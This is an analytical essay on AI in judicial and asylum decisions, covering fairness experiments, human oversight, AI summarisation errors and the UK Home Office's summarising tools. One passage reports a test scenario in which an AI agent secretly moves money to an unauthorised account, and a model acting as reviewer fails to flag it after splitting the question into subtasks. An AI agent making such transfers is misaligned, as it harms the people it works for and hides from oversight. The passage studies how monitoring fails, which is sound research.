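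Intelligence forecasts can be checked against what happens, but this may take years, and by then the agency will have replaced the model it was testing. A forecast can also change what it predicts. If analysts warn of an attack on an embassy and the government doubles the guard, the attackers may stay away, and the warning will look like a false alarm.

Those who would assign work by accuracy reply that courts let judges decide even though their decisions can't be checked against known right answers either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges, even though cases were assigned at random. If the schoolteacher would win before one judge and lose before another, the lack of a known right answer is no reason to think either judge decided correctly.

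The reply shows that people are not a safe default, but it does not show that AI is better. Researchers can measure consistency without knowing the right decisions, by giving the same file to several judges or running it through a model many times. But a system that refused every claim would be perfectly consistent and often wrong. A model may also repeat the same error across many cases. A hundred judges make many different mistakes, and colleagues or higher courts may notice some of them, whereas a single model that misreads how police in one province treat strike organisers could do so in every appeal from there.

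A tribunal could still test a model on parts of the work, such as finding the passages that experts consider relevant or predicting which rulings a higher court will overturn, although the second test measures agreement with other judges. For the decision itself, the tribunal would have to choose between judge and model on grounds other than test results, including objections in principle to letting a machine decide.

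## Keeping some acts for people however well AI performs

A perfectly accurate forecast of an election could not replace the election, because voting is how citizens give someone the power to govern. Some lawyers think judging is similar. They think certain acts lose their point when a machine does them, even flawlessly, so people should keep doing them.

Two senior figures took this position in June 2026. Canada's Chief Justice, Richard Wagner, accepted that AI might summarise documents but said courts should never use it to analyse facts and law to reach a judgment, as Bronskill (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence 'promising and problematic' for courts, chief justice says*. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, called judging "an inherently human business", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He argued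 that AI cannot empathise with people, and that people are less willing to accept a decision against them from a machine than from a human.

Sumption's reasons concern what machines can do and how people react to them, and both could change. One way to find objections of principle is to imagine a machine that decides every case as the best judge would and explains its decisions clearly. An argument that still counts against this machine does not depend on the faults of current AI.

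### What twelve UK judges would keep

In *Interacting with AI at Work*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) held three one-hour focus groups with 12 UK judges. Five sat on the Supreme Court, one on the Court of Appeal, five on the High Court and one in a county court.

The judges wanted to make the final evaluation themselves, and those who hear cases first also wanted to keep fact-finding, since it may depend on who is telling the truth. Most of the Supreme Court judges write their own judgments and wanted to keep doing so. One said an assistant might prepare a chronology, but the judge would go back to the individual documents when writing.

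They were more willing to hand over work that comes before or after the decision, such as setting out the facts in an appeal, where a lower court has already found them, or rewriting a judgment for the public or for a child. Some saw a case for AI help with first drafts in busy lower courts. One could imagine a cheap AI tool settling a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but not sending someone to prison or taking children into care.

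One judge thought society might insist, as a matter of principle, that a human decide whether to remove children from their families: "It doesn't matter whether the AI would do it better." Another possibility raised in the same discussion was that attitudes might shift after 15 years of AI making other decisions. Twelve judges, most of them very senior, cannot represent the whole judiciary, and they have an interest in the importance of their own work. But their answers show that even people who believe in human judging would not reserve every case for humans.

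### A hearing by someone who can understand

The schoolteacher who has appealed for protection may want not only the right result but also to tell her story to someone who knows what fear is and who has to listen before deciding. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that legal procedures respect people by treating them as having their own view to present on how a rule applies to them. Several of the UK judges spoke of catharsis, meaning that a person who loses can move on after a fair hearing.

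Catharsis is partly an empirical matter. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested how fair Americans considered human and AI hearings. Participants read about a man who lost a case before either a human or an algorithm, with or without a hearing. The first experiment covered a refund for a camera, bail and a sentence for manslaughter, and the second covered only bail. The study also varied whether anyone could work out how much each factor had counted in the decision. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

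| Change | Effect in 2020 (1,710 people) | Effect in 2021 (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Decision that people can trace instead of one they cannot | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The first row supports Sumption, since people rated the algorithm as less fair. But a hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge by similar amounts, which is surprising if a hearing matters only when a human listens. An algorithm that offered both a hearing and a traceable decision scored about as well as a human who offered neither. An exploratory analysis linked the fairness gap more closely to doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness than to the man's chance to be heard. If those doubts explain the gap, it may shrink as people come to regard AI as accurate.

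These experiments described an imaginary algorithm and predate ChatGPT, but newer ones still find a gap. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 264 people rated a decision as less fair when told that an AI judge had made it. They rated a joint decision by a human and an AI about as fair as a human one.

A much larger study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), reports two experiments with 7,651 people on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Having a human review the algorithm's recommendation and keep the final say eliminated the gap, even when the review was minimal, except among Black liberals, for whom it closed only part of the gap. The paper warns of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate.

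If the only aim is to make losing parties accept decisions, a judge who spends forty seconds on the file may be enough. People who think the teacher is owed a real hearing have to argue that such a judge would wrong her even if she never found out. That argument would still favor a human judge over a perfect machine if she is owed the attention of another person who could suffer as she has. If she is owed only a decision-maker that understands her evidence and responds to it, the perfect machine would qualify.

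If the teacher is owed a human hearing, she could presumably give it up. Suppose, with invented figures, that human judges wrongly reject 20% of genuine claims like hers and a machine wrongly rejects 5%. She might well choose the machine, and a tribunal that refused to let her would be protecting something other than her right to be heard. The tribunal could instead guarantee a human hearing to anyone who asks. But if that hearing takes two years and the machine takes two days, many claimants will give it up only because they cannot wait.

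This argument would have people listen to the claimant, judge credibility, do the evaluation and make the decision, since a hearing means little if the listener doesn't decide. It supports reserving the credibility judgment for people even if they turn out to be poor at spotting lies. It gives an audit firm little reason to reserve any task for people, because no one is owed a hearing when the firm checks invoices.

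### The authority to give orders

If the judge dismisses the teacher's appeal, officials may be able to deport her. In his 2025 speech *AI and the Judicial System*, Richard Niall, the Chief Justice of Victoria, argued that making orders is the most important thing judges do. Orders authorise the state to imprison people or evict them from their homes. He thinks people comply with orders only if they have enough respect for the process behind them, so an order's validity depends on how it was made.

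Niall regards AI's inaccuracies as a practical problem that better practice and technology will probably address. He thinks courts would still have to ask which tasks they ought to delegate, even to a system that could do them well.

Judges may not currently delegate their power to decide to a clerk or a program, but legislatures can change the law. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new democracy in which elected people write the laws and a state-run language model called "Judge.AI" applies them. He argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, ought to welcome such a system. If voters approved it, the machine's orders would have a democratic basis.

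Defenders of human office can reply that a judge does more than apply statutes. Judges live under the laws they enforce, and they can resign or refuse to take part in an injustice. A government would also have to work hard to control a thousand judges, whereas whoever controls Judge.AI could change every future ruling with one update. The danger of political control would remain even if Judge.AI were perfect when first deployed, although a country might reduce it by putting the software under independent control.

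The authority of an office reserves the decision and the sign-off for the officeholder, but little else. A judge who adopts an AI draft after a quick read has still exercised that authority. Courts need a further rule to require more of the officeholder, such as the one in *Morgan* that the officer who decides must personally consider the evidence.

### Reasons that belong to the decider

A ruling is supposed to give the judge's reasons for the decision. If the judge dismisses the teacher's appeal on instinct and an assistant then writes a persuasive explanation, the text is a defence of the result and may have nothing to do with how the judge reached it. Having to give genuine reasons also limits what judges can decide, because they have to reconsider any result they cannot justify.

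Some legal scholars conclude that AI cannot write a judgment, however convincing its text, because they think human and machine judging differ in kind. In their view, a passage counts as fact-finding only if its author assessed the evidence by the proper method, and a machine that produces the right words has only behaved as though it were following the law. They also predict that AI will never acquire the understanding that judging requires, but later systems could prove that prediction wrong.

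Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, tries to make an argument that doesn't depend on AI's present limits. He argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it accurately predicted how a good human judge would decide, because it would base its predictions on correlations between features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a later chapter on the focus groups by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, quotes one of the UK judges with a similar worry, that a system working on a predictive basis is "just not reasoning". A lawyer can advise a client by predicting how the court will rule, but the judge has to work out what the right ruling is.

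Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, rejects this whole approach. He argues that the output matters, not the method, just as with a system that diagnoses illness reliably. In his test, a program and, say, ten average human judges perform the same tasks, and a panel of experts grades each opinion by how well it persuades them, without knowing who wrote it. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average judge.

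Volokh would give AI more authority in stages. If an AI assistant's draft opinions consistently persuaded judges to adopt them, he would let the assistant decide cases. It would construct the best argument for each possible result and choose the result with the most persuasive argument. He accepts that this would probably require constitutional changes. He proposes a different test for finding facts, so persuasiveness would not determine whether the teacher is telling the truth.

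Persuasiveness is a weak test of a ruling if the panel reads only the opinion. An opinion can be clear and convincing even if it leaves out relevant evidence, such as the paragraph about bribes in the ninth country report, and the panel would not know that anything was missing. Giving the panel the whole file would help, but a well-written wrong answer can still persuade experts.

Volokh's reply to demands for genuine reasons would have force because human judges can also decide first and justify later, and nobody can check whether they did. AI systems may also do more than match patterns. Many now write out intermediate steps before answering, though those steps may not reveal what produced the answer. If a perfect machine decided for exactly the reasons it gave, the demand for genuine reasons would no longer count against it.

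A human judge who signed reasons written by AI would still not meet this demand. It therefore rules out the popular split in which the judge picks the result and AI writes the justification. Whoever does the evaluation would also have to work out the written reasons, though an assistant could correct the grammar or check the citations.

### Someone who can bear the blame

One of the UK judges said that "judges are personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name" and therefore have to check all of it. If a machine wrongly sends the teacher home, it may be unclear whom she could blame, because the developers did not foresee the mistake, the tribunal's staff could not have detected it, and the machine cannot feel guilt or suffer a penalty. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that when a machine learns from experience,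 its makers and operators may have too little control over its behaviour to be fairly blamed for it.

The law could make an organisation pay for the harm whether or not anyone was at fault. This could compensate the teacher, but she may also want someone to admit that they wronged her. An institution can apologise and reform itself, and people within it chose to buy the system and decided how much testing was enough. The gap in responsibility is therefore smaller than it first appears, at least where those people had good reason to expect mistakes.

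Requiring a human signature closes the gap in responsibility only if the person signing could have prevented the error. Blaming a judge for an omission that no reasonable check would have revealed is unfair to the judge and doesn't help the teacher understand what went wrong. Whether anyone is actually blamed is a separate, empirical question. As a principle, the need for someone to blame would require people to keep the sign-off and enough of the checking and evaluation to deserve blame for errors.

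This argument depends more than the others on AI making mistakes, because if AI made none, there would be no mistakes to blame anyone for. It is therefore a weaker reason than the others to keep an act for people however well AI performs.

| Argument | Against a perfect machine | Subtasks it would reserve |
|---|---|---|
| The person affected is owed a human hearing | Survives if the attention of another person is itself what is owed | Hearing the person, credibility judgment, evaluation, decision |
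| Only an office-holder may use public power | Survives until lawmakers give the office to a machine | Decision, sign-off |
| Reasons must be the decider's own | Survives only against a person who signs reasons that AI supplied | Evaluation and written reasons, kept together |
| Someone must be able to bear blame | Largely falls away | Sign-off, with enough checking and evaluation to make blame fair |

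None of the four directly reserves retrieval or summarising.

### Choices that turn on a patient's values

In medicine, the act most worth reserving for a person is often the patient's rather than the doctor's. A patient with advanced cancer has to choose between longer survival and fewer side effects. Even if software predicted her choice perfectly, she would not yet have made it, and she might change her mind while talking it over. The same argument applies to a doctor who is sure of knowing what she wants.

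If a patient can no longer choose, someone else must try to say what she would have wanted, so accuracy matters much more. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that human proxies misstate patients' wishes in about a third of cases. Some patients also have nobody to ask, and a public guardian may be a stranger to them.

Sim and colleagues built an AI proxy on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and tested it in Singapore with 15 people aged 40 and over. Participants trained the proxy on their preferences and then considered whether they would want resuscitation in five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They agreed with the proxy 86.7% of the time. Nobody tested relatives on the same questions, and the participants were imagining illnesses they might never have, so the study does not show that the proxy would do better than a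 relative.

Participants could see such a system drawing out their wishes, helping them think through scenarios, defending those wishes in a family dispute, or acting as a proxy whose decisions a person had to approve. Six of the 15 could not name anyone they trusted to act for them, so a loving relative may not be a realistic alternative to an AI proxy in their case.

An accurate record of someone's wishes can also go out of date. The participants were 53 on average, and a proxy trained at that age might have to speak for them at 80. People rarely update the written care plans that hospitals use now. Sim and colleagues favour an AI advocate that keeps learning a person's values and speaks for them in discussions about care, leaving the decision to people.

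## The objection that decisions do not divide cleanly

Some legal scholars reject the assumption behind the court rules that letting AI assist a judge is safer than letting it decide, because a person stays in charge. These scholars do not want machines to judge, and they doubt that AI can reason about law at all. But they argue that mixing a judge's work with a machine's is often worse than openly giving the task to one or the other.

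### Delegation that nobody has announced

Critics argue that pairing people with machines won't necessarily cancel out the weaknesses of both, even though lists of what each does well, such as Fitts's, suggest it will. People tend to assume that a machine approaches a problem as they do, so they look for the mistakes a person would make. They find it especially hard to spot errors in work they do badly themselves, which is the work institutions most want to hand over. If the judge's attention fades and they start adopting whatever the assistant produces, the tribunal has delegated the decision without saying so.

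Unannounced delegation can do more harm than open delegation. A legislature that wanted software to decide protection claims would have to pass a law, and somebody would ask how often the software was wrong. Software that only "supports" the judge attracts less scrutiny, because the judge is supposed to catch its mistakes. A tribunal might therefore end up in practice letting a tool decide claims alone, even though nobody would trust it to do so.

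The critics also suspect that assistance appeals to people partly because it is the middle option. Shoppers offered a cheap, a medium and an expensive product often choose the medium one. Similarly, judging without AI can look safe but old-fashioned, and full automation can look advanced but risky. An assisted judge can then seem a sensible compromise, whether or not the arrangement works.

Experiments support part of this argument. In the analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but they did better than people alone. So a court that is not allowed to leave decisions to AI could still gain from assistance, even if openly delegating them would be more accurate. To show that a court should refuse help with a particular task, the critics would need evidence that the help makes judges worse at it.

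### Six degrees of AI involvement

The same critics distinguish six degrees to which AI can take part in a court case.

| Degree | What the AI does | Example from the schoolteacher's appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Work before and after the decision | Receives and sorts filings, answers routine questions, formats or anonymises the ruling | Checks that her appeal form is complete |
| Organising | Extracts, filters and arranges existing material, or transcribes speech | Puts the twelve country reports in date order |
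| Summarising | Condenses evidence, expert opinions or case law | Writes the two-page chronology |
| Detecting features | Points out things the judge did not know, such as similar cases, predictions or possible signs of lying | Finds rulings about other strike organisers |
| Answering questions about the case | Applies the law to facts the judge supplies | Says whether two detentions would amount to persecution |
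| Drafting | Writes one or more rulings and may recommend one | Drafts a dismissal and rates it unlikely to be overturned |

Organising the material changes how the judge sees it but not what it contains. Summarising removes some of the content, and the software partly determines which parts. Detection adds information. AI that answers questions about the case is already doing legal assessment, and AI that writes a draft gives the judge a complete decision to adopt by signing.

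The critics would readily reassign only the first two degrees to AI. Much of this work never needed a judge's skills, so software can do a whole task while the judge does others. They call this a division of labour, as opposed to a judge and a machine working jointly on one task. A court must still test whether the tool works properly, but after that the critics see no additional danger in using it alongside a judge.

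Transcription shows why they are relaxed about such work. If speech-to-text software at the hearing writes "May" when the teacher says "March", the discrepancy could damage her case, but everyone in the room can read the transcript as it appears and correct it.

From summarising onwards, the software's contribution becomes difficult to separate from the judge's. Suppose the judge uses the software's chronology to choose which pages of the interview to read, and so overlooks the conflict between the two arrest dates. The software omitted the conflict and the judge did not look for it, so neither did the summarising alone. For tasks like this, the critics want a deliberate decision about whether AI or a judge should do the work, even if the result is a ban on AI. Anyone unhappy with the result should argue openly for a different idea of what judges are for.

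Judges in today's courts may not delegate their decisions, so an open choice about using AI to draft rulings would mostly mean a ban. A ban on AI summaries would also end a use that the English and Victorian courts accept, and might make claimants wait longer for a hearing.

The boundary between organising and summarising is also less clear than the critics suggest. They count filtering as organising if the judge sets the criterion, but a filter can remove the ninth report altogether, whereas a summary might at least mention it. How much searches and summaries change decisions is an empirical question.

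### A judge who thinks through the machine

Baum and Laux distinguish a human who is necessary to a process from one who can only correct it. They also distinguish people who form their view of a case independently of the machine from people who use its output in forming that view. This second distinction helps explain the critics' worry.

One judge might read the teacher's transcript and note the dates of her arrests before opening the assistant's chronology. Another might start with the chronology and use the transcript to confirm each entry. Both have read evidence and can refuse to sign, so their roles look the same on an organisation chart, but only the first judge has independent notes to compare with the chronology.

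Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant misses an important discrepancy in 10% of transcripts, and a judge reading alone misses one in 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of transcripts. If the judge reads only the passages the chronology points to, the judge will miss everything the assistant missed, and the figure stays at 10%. That judge may still correct a wrong date, but is not independently checking what the assistant selected.

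People who rely on a machine to form a judgment may reach better conclusions than they could unaided. A radiologist cannot see a lung without a scanner, and an analyst may need software to find any pattern in a million messages. But it is a mistake to count their agreement with the machine as a second opinion, because they used its output to form their own.

Independence is also a matter of degree. The same interpreter's error may mislead both the judge and the assistant, even if they work separately. And a judge who reads everything first saves no time, which removes the main reason for buying the assistant. English judges must read the underlying documents, but they can do so after the summary has shaped what they look for.

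### What happened when AI split the questions

Between November 2025 and February 2026, Xu and colleagues tested a clear division of labour in which GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks and rated its confidence in each from 0 to 1. People had to answer every subtask rated below 0.8 and could comment on the rest. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

The researchers compared this with unaided people and with the model answering the whole question. They used 122 test questions on which the model was least confident for each type of material.

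| Type of question | Number | Unaided people | AI alone | Split into subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that require searching | 20 | 9 right | 6 | 11 |
| Long texts | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 (35.2%) | 46 (37.7%) | 36 (29.5%) |

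Overall, splitting the questions did worse than leaving them whole. Splitting worked best on factual questions that are answered in steps, such as finding the year of one event and then finding who held an office that year. The model referred almost half of those steps to people, who could look up each one separately.

On long texts, people contributed almost nothing to the 25-point gain over their unaided score. The model referred only 0.5% of the subtasks to them, and it got just as many questions right without splitting them.

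Science questions often required weighing several kinds of expert evidence together. On some, the model answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.9, without outside help, and still reached the wrong answer. The correct option always came first in that set, which may have inflated the scores of participants who guessed unaided. The participants were also not scientists.

As with the gardening conversation, GPT-5-mini split another deception question by topic. In this one, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, but none about whether the agent was acting suspiciously. It answered all 14 confidently and referred none to a person.

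The model could answer the deception questions, since it got 14 of the 17 right when it took them whole. Splitting got none right, whereas guessing yes or no would have got about half, which suggests that the final step often didn't answer the question. Seventeen cases are too few for a reliable failure rate, and the other sets failed somewhat differently. In one example, the model checked a false claim and referred two subtasks, but these were about sources and other possible motives. Without the deception questions, splitting got 36 of 105 right, compared with 34 for people and 32 for the model, so its overall deficit came entirely from the deception questions.

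A stronger model might split questions better, but the experiment shows a weakness in any system that consults people only about subtasks where its confidence is low. Such a system can be confident in its answer to every subtask even if the list of subtasks is incomplete. On the larger set of 306 deception questions, the model's confidence also failed to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

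Sending each whole question to either people or AI avoided the need to split decisions but barely improved accuracy. On 952 questions, the best rule for assigning them was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for AI alone, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and confidence scores were poor at identifying those questions.

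### Requiring evidence that oversight works

Several scholars conclude that individual judges should not bear the whole burden of oversight. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, considers the skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to the oversight required by the EU's AI Act, and finds the task too big for them alone. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) argues that judges may lack full control over the systems they are supposed to supervise. It proposes dedicated bodies that would combine human involvement in a system's design with human review of its use.

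Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, has proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it should have to justify the choice in writing. If the agency relied on human oversight as a safeguard, it would need empirical evidence that this form of oversight works. It would then publish the justification for public review and approval.

A tribunal could gather such evidence by giving judges summaries of old appeals, some with a planted omission, and counting how many of the omissions they notice. If they notice few, the tribunal could no longer cite their review as protection. It would have to drop the tool or show that the summaries were safe without review, which is close to the open choice the critics want. The method works better for omissions and wrong dates than for evaluation, where people would disagree about whether a planted error was an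 error.

The critics welcome Green's proposal but expect some institutions to write strained justifications for tools they have already decided to buy. They think the proposal would make it harder, but not impossible, to introduce AI indirectly. They would still accept a ban for tasks in which the two contributions still cannot be separated.

Another reply is to redesign the work so that AI cannot take over its direction. Some designs include "non-delegable junctures", stages at which the process stops until a person has written the criteria for what follows. For example, before the assistant searches the twelve reports, the judge would have to write down what would show that the teacher is still in danger. The judge must write these criteria rather than approve the assistant's suggestions, because approving them would again leave part of the judge's thinking to the assistant.

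In the deception experiment, a person at such a stage could have written "Is this agent acting suspiciously?" as a subtask that the model had to include. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar fix, in which the system first identifies the type of task and then tells the model to generate questions about the agent's behaviour. They also suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, which would keep the context that splitting loses.

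Criteria written in advance can be incomplete too. A judge who asks for evidence about arrests of strike organisers may not think to ask about bribes, and an assistant that followed the instruction exactly would skip the paragraph about them in the ninth report. The judge would need to read some of the reports directly and revise the criteria if necessary, which limits how much reading the assistant can save.

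## Whether a summary or a search already shapes the decision

People who would delegate preparation to an assistant but leave judgment to a person assume that the preparation doesn't decide the outcome. Their critics think a summary or a set of search results can settle a case before the decision-maker starts weighing it. The disagreement is partly factual, because it depends on how often assistants leave things out, whether the missing material would have mattered, and whether the decision-maker finds it anyway.

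### Three accurate summaries of one interview

Suppose that on page 63 of her interview, two pages after giving May instead of March as the date of her first arrest, the schoolteacher corrects herself without being asked and explains that May was the second arrest. An assistant could report this in at least three ways:

- Police arrested her twice in the spring.
- She dated her first arrest to March and later to May.
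- She dated her first arrest to March and later to May, then explained unprompted that May was the second arrest.

All three are true. The first gives the judge nothing to weigh, the second gives a reason to doubt her, and the third removes most of that reason. Hesitations are just as hard to summarize. If the transcript notes a long pause before she names the officer who held her, whoever writes the summary has to decide whether to mention it, which is already a small judgment about her credibility.

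Selection does not always matter this much. The share of decisions that a summary changes is roughly

m × k × u

The share of decisions that a summary changes is m × k × u, where m is the share of summaries that leave out something relevant, k is the chance that the missing item would have changed the result, and u is the chance that the decision-maker never sees it elsewhere. With invented values of 20%, 10% and 50%, summaries change 1% of decisions. If a judge reads every transcript in full, u is close to zero. Most research on AI summaries measures only m.

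### The Home Office pilots

The UK's Home Office, which decides asylum claims before any appeal to a tribunal, now uses two AI tools on this kind of document. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search is a chat assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in each country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports small pilots of both from 2024.

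| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged | 334 with, 95 without | 270 with, 214 without |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Doubts about accuracy | 23% of users not fully confident | 5% of respondents not confident |

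The survey percentages represent very few people. For the summarising tool, there were 26 replies, so 23% is six caseworkers. Only 42% of respondents thought its summaries contained the right amount of information, although 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly.

Technical specialists checked every summary for accuracy before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without AI. The pilot's reassuring results therefore apply to the tool combined with this check.

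Reviewers sampled decisions from both groups and upheld a similar proportion in each, and none of the faults they found was related to the tool. For the most common nationality, outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups. There were too few cases to test every other kind of claimant.

The Home Office relied on 11 interviews to judge whether summaries change decisions, and nobody interviewed felt that the summary had influenced them. But interviews can miss influence that people don't notice, because a caseworker who never learned of the correction on page 63 would also have reported no influence. The Home Office did not have caseworkers decide the same claim with and without a summary, which would have been a more direct test.

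The evaluation also does not show whether caseworkers saved the 23 minutes when rereading a transcript or during their only full reading of it. The saving was 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, so caseworkers without the tool took about 72 minutes. Some users described the summary as a refresher, and someone returning to a familiar case may lose little by rereading less of it. But if caseworkers saved the time on their only full reading, the summary replaced part of the evidence. The summaries also gave no page references, which the designers left out to simplify the pilot, so a caseworker who doubted a line had to search the transcript for it.

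### The legal opinion and the rollout

In March 2026 the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They start from the premise that both tools write new text. An index would point the caseworker to the evidence, whereas these tools may filter out facts that the law requires the caseworker to consider.

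A caseworker who relies on a summary that omits a relevant fact may have failed to take that fact into account, which is a legal ground for overturning the decision. If the summary contains an error, the decision may rest on a mistake of fact. The barristers also argue that the Home Office has a duty to investigate how accurate the tools are. They say claimants have a right to know that officials are using AI on their claims and to see the summaries, and that withholding this information is likely to be unlawful. A campaign group commissioned the opinion, and a court might not accept its arguments.

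The barristers doubt that the tools can save time if caseworkers really read everything. They also object that the pilot measured quality by comparing how many decisions reviewers upheld in each group, which does not show whether the tool picked out the facts that mattered. They think the Home Office should have measured that.

Asked about accuracy, Norris (2026) repeated the pilot's 9% and 23% figures in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament on 20 April, and said that the summarising tool was not yet in operational use. It went live a week later. On 28 April Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, told Parliament that the tool could not decide a claim and that caseworkers had to read all the evidence specific to the claimant. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers do not have to compare the AI's output with the source. Both statements can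 be true, since a person can read a transcript without checking a summary against it.

All asylum caseworkers had access to the search tool in July 2025. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, though some reports name the older GPT-4.

EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists checked 203 summaries in live use between April and July 2026, and 22% failed a first review. At a second stage, they checked 56 summaries and failed 30. Campaigners point out that 203 is about 0.3% of the estimated 70,000 cases in that period. The reliability of the failure rate depends more on how many summaries were checked and how officials chose them than on the fraction checked. If officials drew the 203 at random, the true failure rate at the first review is probably between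 about 16% and 28%.

The definition of a failure matters more. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a newsletter article by theslowai that draws on freedom of information replies, reports that reviewers score each summary on five criteria. One is whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low score on that criterion cannot make a summary fail. The 22% may therefore leave out summaries that are missing key facts, the fault a caseworker is least able to see. It also can't be compared directly with the pilot's 9%, which did count missing information.

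Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If roughly 22% of summaries were faulty, caseworkers missed or did not report most of the faults.

The Open Rights Group also found that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month from April 2026 than a year earlier. Many things affect that number, so the drop doesn't show that the tool slows caseworkers down, but the totals don't show the saving from the pilot either. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the borders inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections. The Home Office maintains that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information.

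### What language models change when they summarise

Controlled studies have found several kinds of distortion. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models overgeneralised the findings, typically by changing a statement that a treatment "was effective" in a particular group of patients to a claim that it "is effective". GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse. In a direct comparison, the odds of a summary containing a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for AI summaries as for human ones.

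A summary could change the teacher's country reports in the same way. "Officers in two towns released detainees for bribes in 2023" could become "police release detainees for bribes", which would make her explanation for her release seem better supported than it is.

Sam Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) used real care records for 617 older people in London. Rickman had language models summarize each record and a copy with the person's gender swapped, so any systematic difference between the two summaries had to come from the model. Google's Gemma, released in 2024, described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. It might call a man's medical history complex but describe a woman with the same history as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3, from the same year, showed no such difference,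 so an institution has to test the model it uses.

Clinical summaries omit material more often than they invent it. Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare notes written by GPT-4 with transcripts of the consultations. The clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and judged that the notes wrongly omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. They rated 44% of the inventions but only about 17% of the omissions as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. There were still more major omissions (286) than major inventions (84).

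An asylum interview is more like a story than a scientific paper, because much of the meaning is implied and events may come out of order. In *Reading Subtext* (2024), Melanie Subbiah and colleagues asked writers to judge AI summaries of their own unpublished short stories. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 each misrepresented something in more than half of their summaries. Only the writers knew exactly what they had meant, and ratings by AI systems did not match theirs well. In an asylum claim, the claimant has that knowledge but does not see the summary.

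These studies measured the text, not what readers did with it. A 2025 study by Abeer Alessa and colleagues measured both. It tested five families of models, including Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found that summaries changed the tone of the original in about 26% of cases. People then read either a product review or an AI summary of it, and said they would buy the product 52% of the time after the review and 84% after the summary. Choosing headphones is very different from ruling on persecution, and experienced judges may be harder to sway. But the experiment shows that u is not always small and that a change of emphasis can change a choice.

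The models in these studies are old as of late 2026, and better ones probably make some of these errors less often. When the newsletter's author informally tested four chatbots on health questions in October 2026, the errors were gone but the omissions remained. Institutions also upgrade slowly. GPT-4o was among the models that overgeneralised most in 2025, and the Home Office was using it on asylum interviews a year later.

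### What a search leaves out

People are poor judges of their own searches. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron studied a lawsuit with about 40,000 documents, in which the lawyers searched by keyword and believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but had found only about 20%. The share of relevant documents that a search finds is called recall, and a searcher cannot calculate it from the results alone because it also depends on the relevant documents the search missed.

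People who read every document can still miss relevant ones. They get tired, and they disagree about what is relevant. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared human reviewers who read every document in a collection with lawyers who used software that learned from examples. On average, the software-assisted searches found 76.7% of the relevant documents and the human reviewers found 59.3%.

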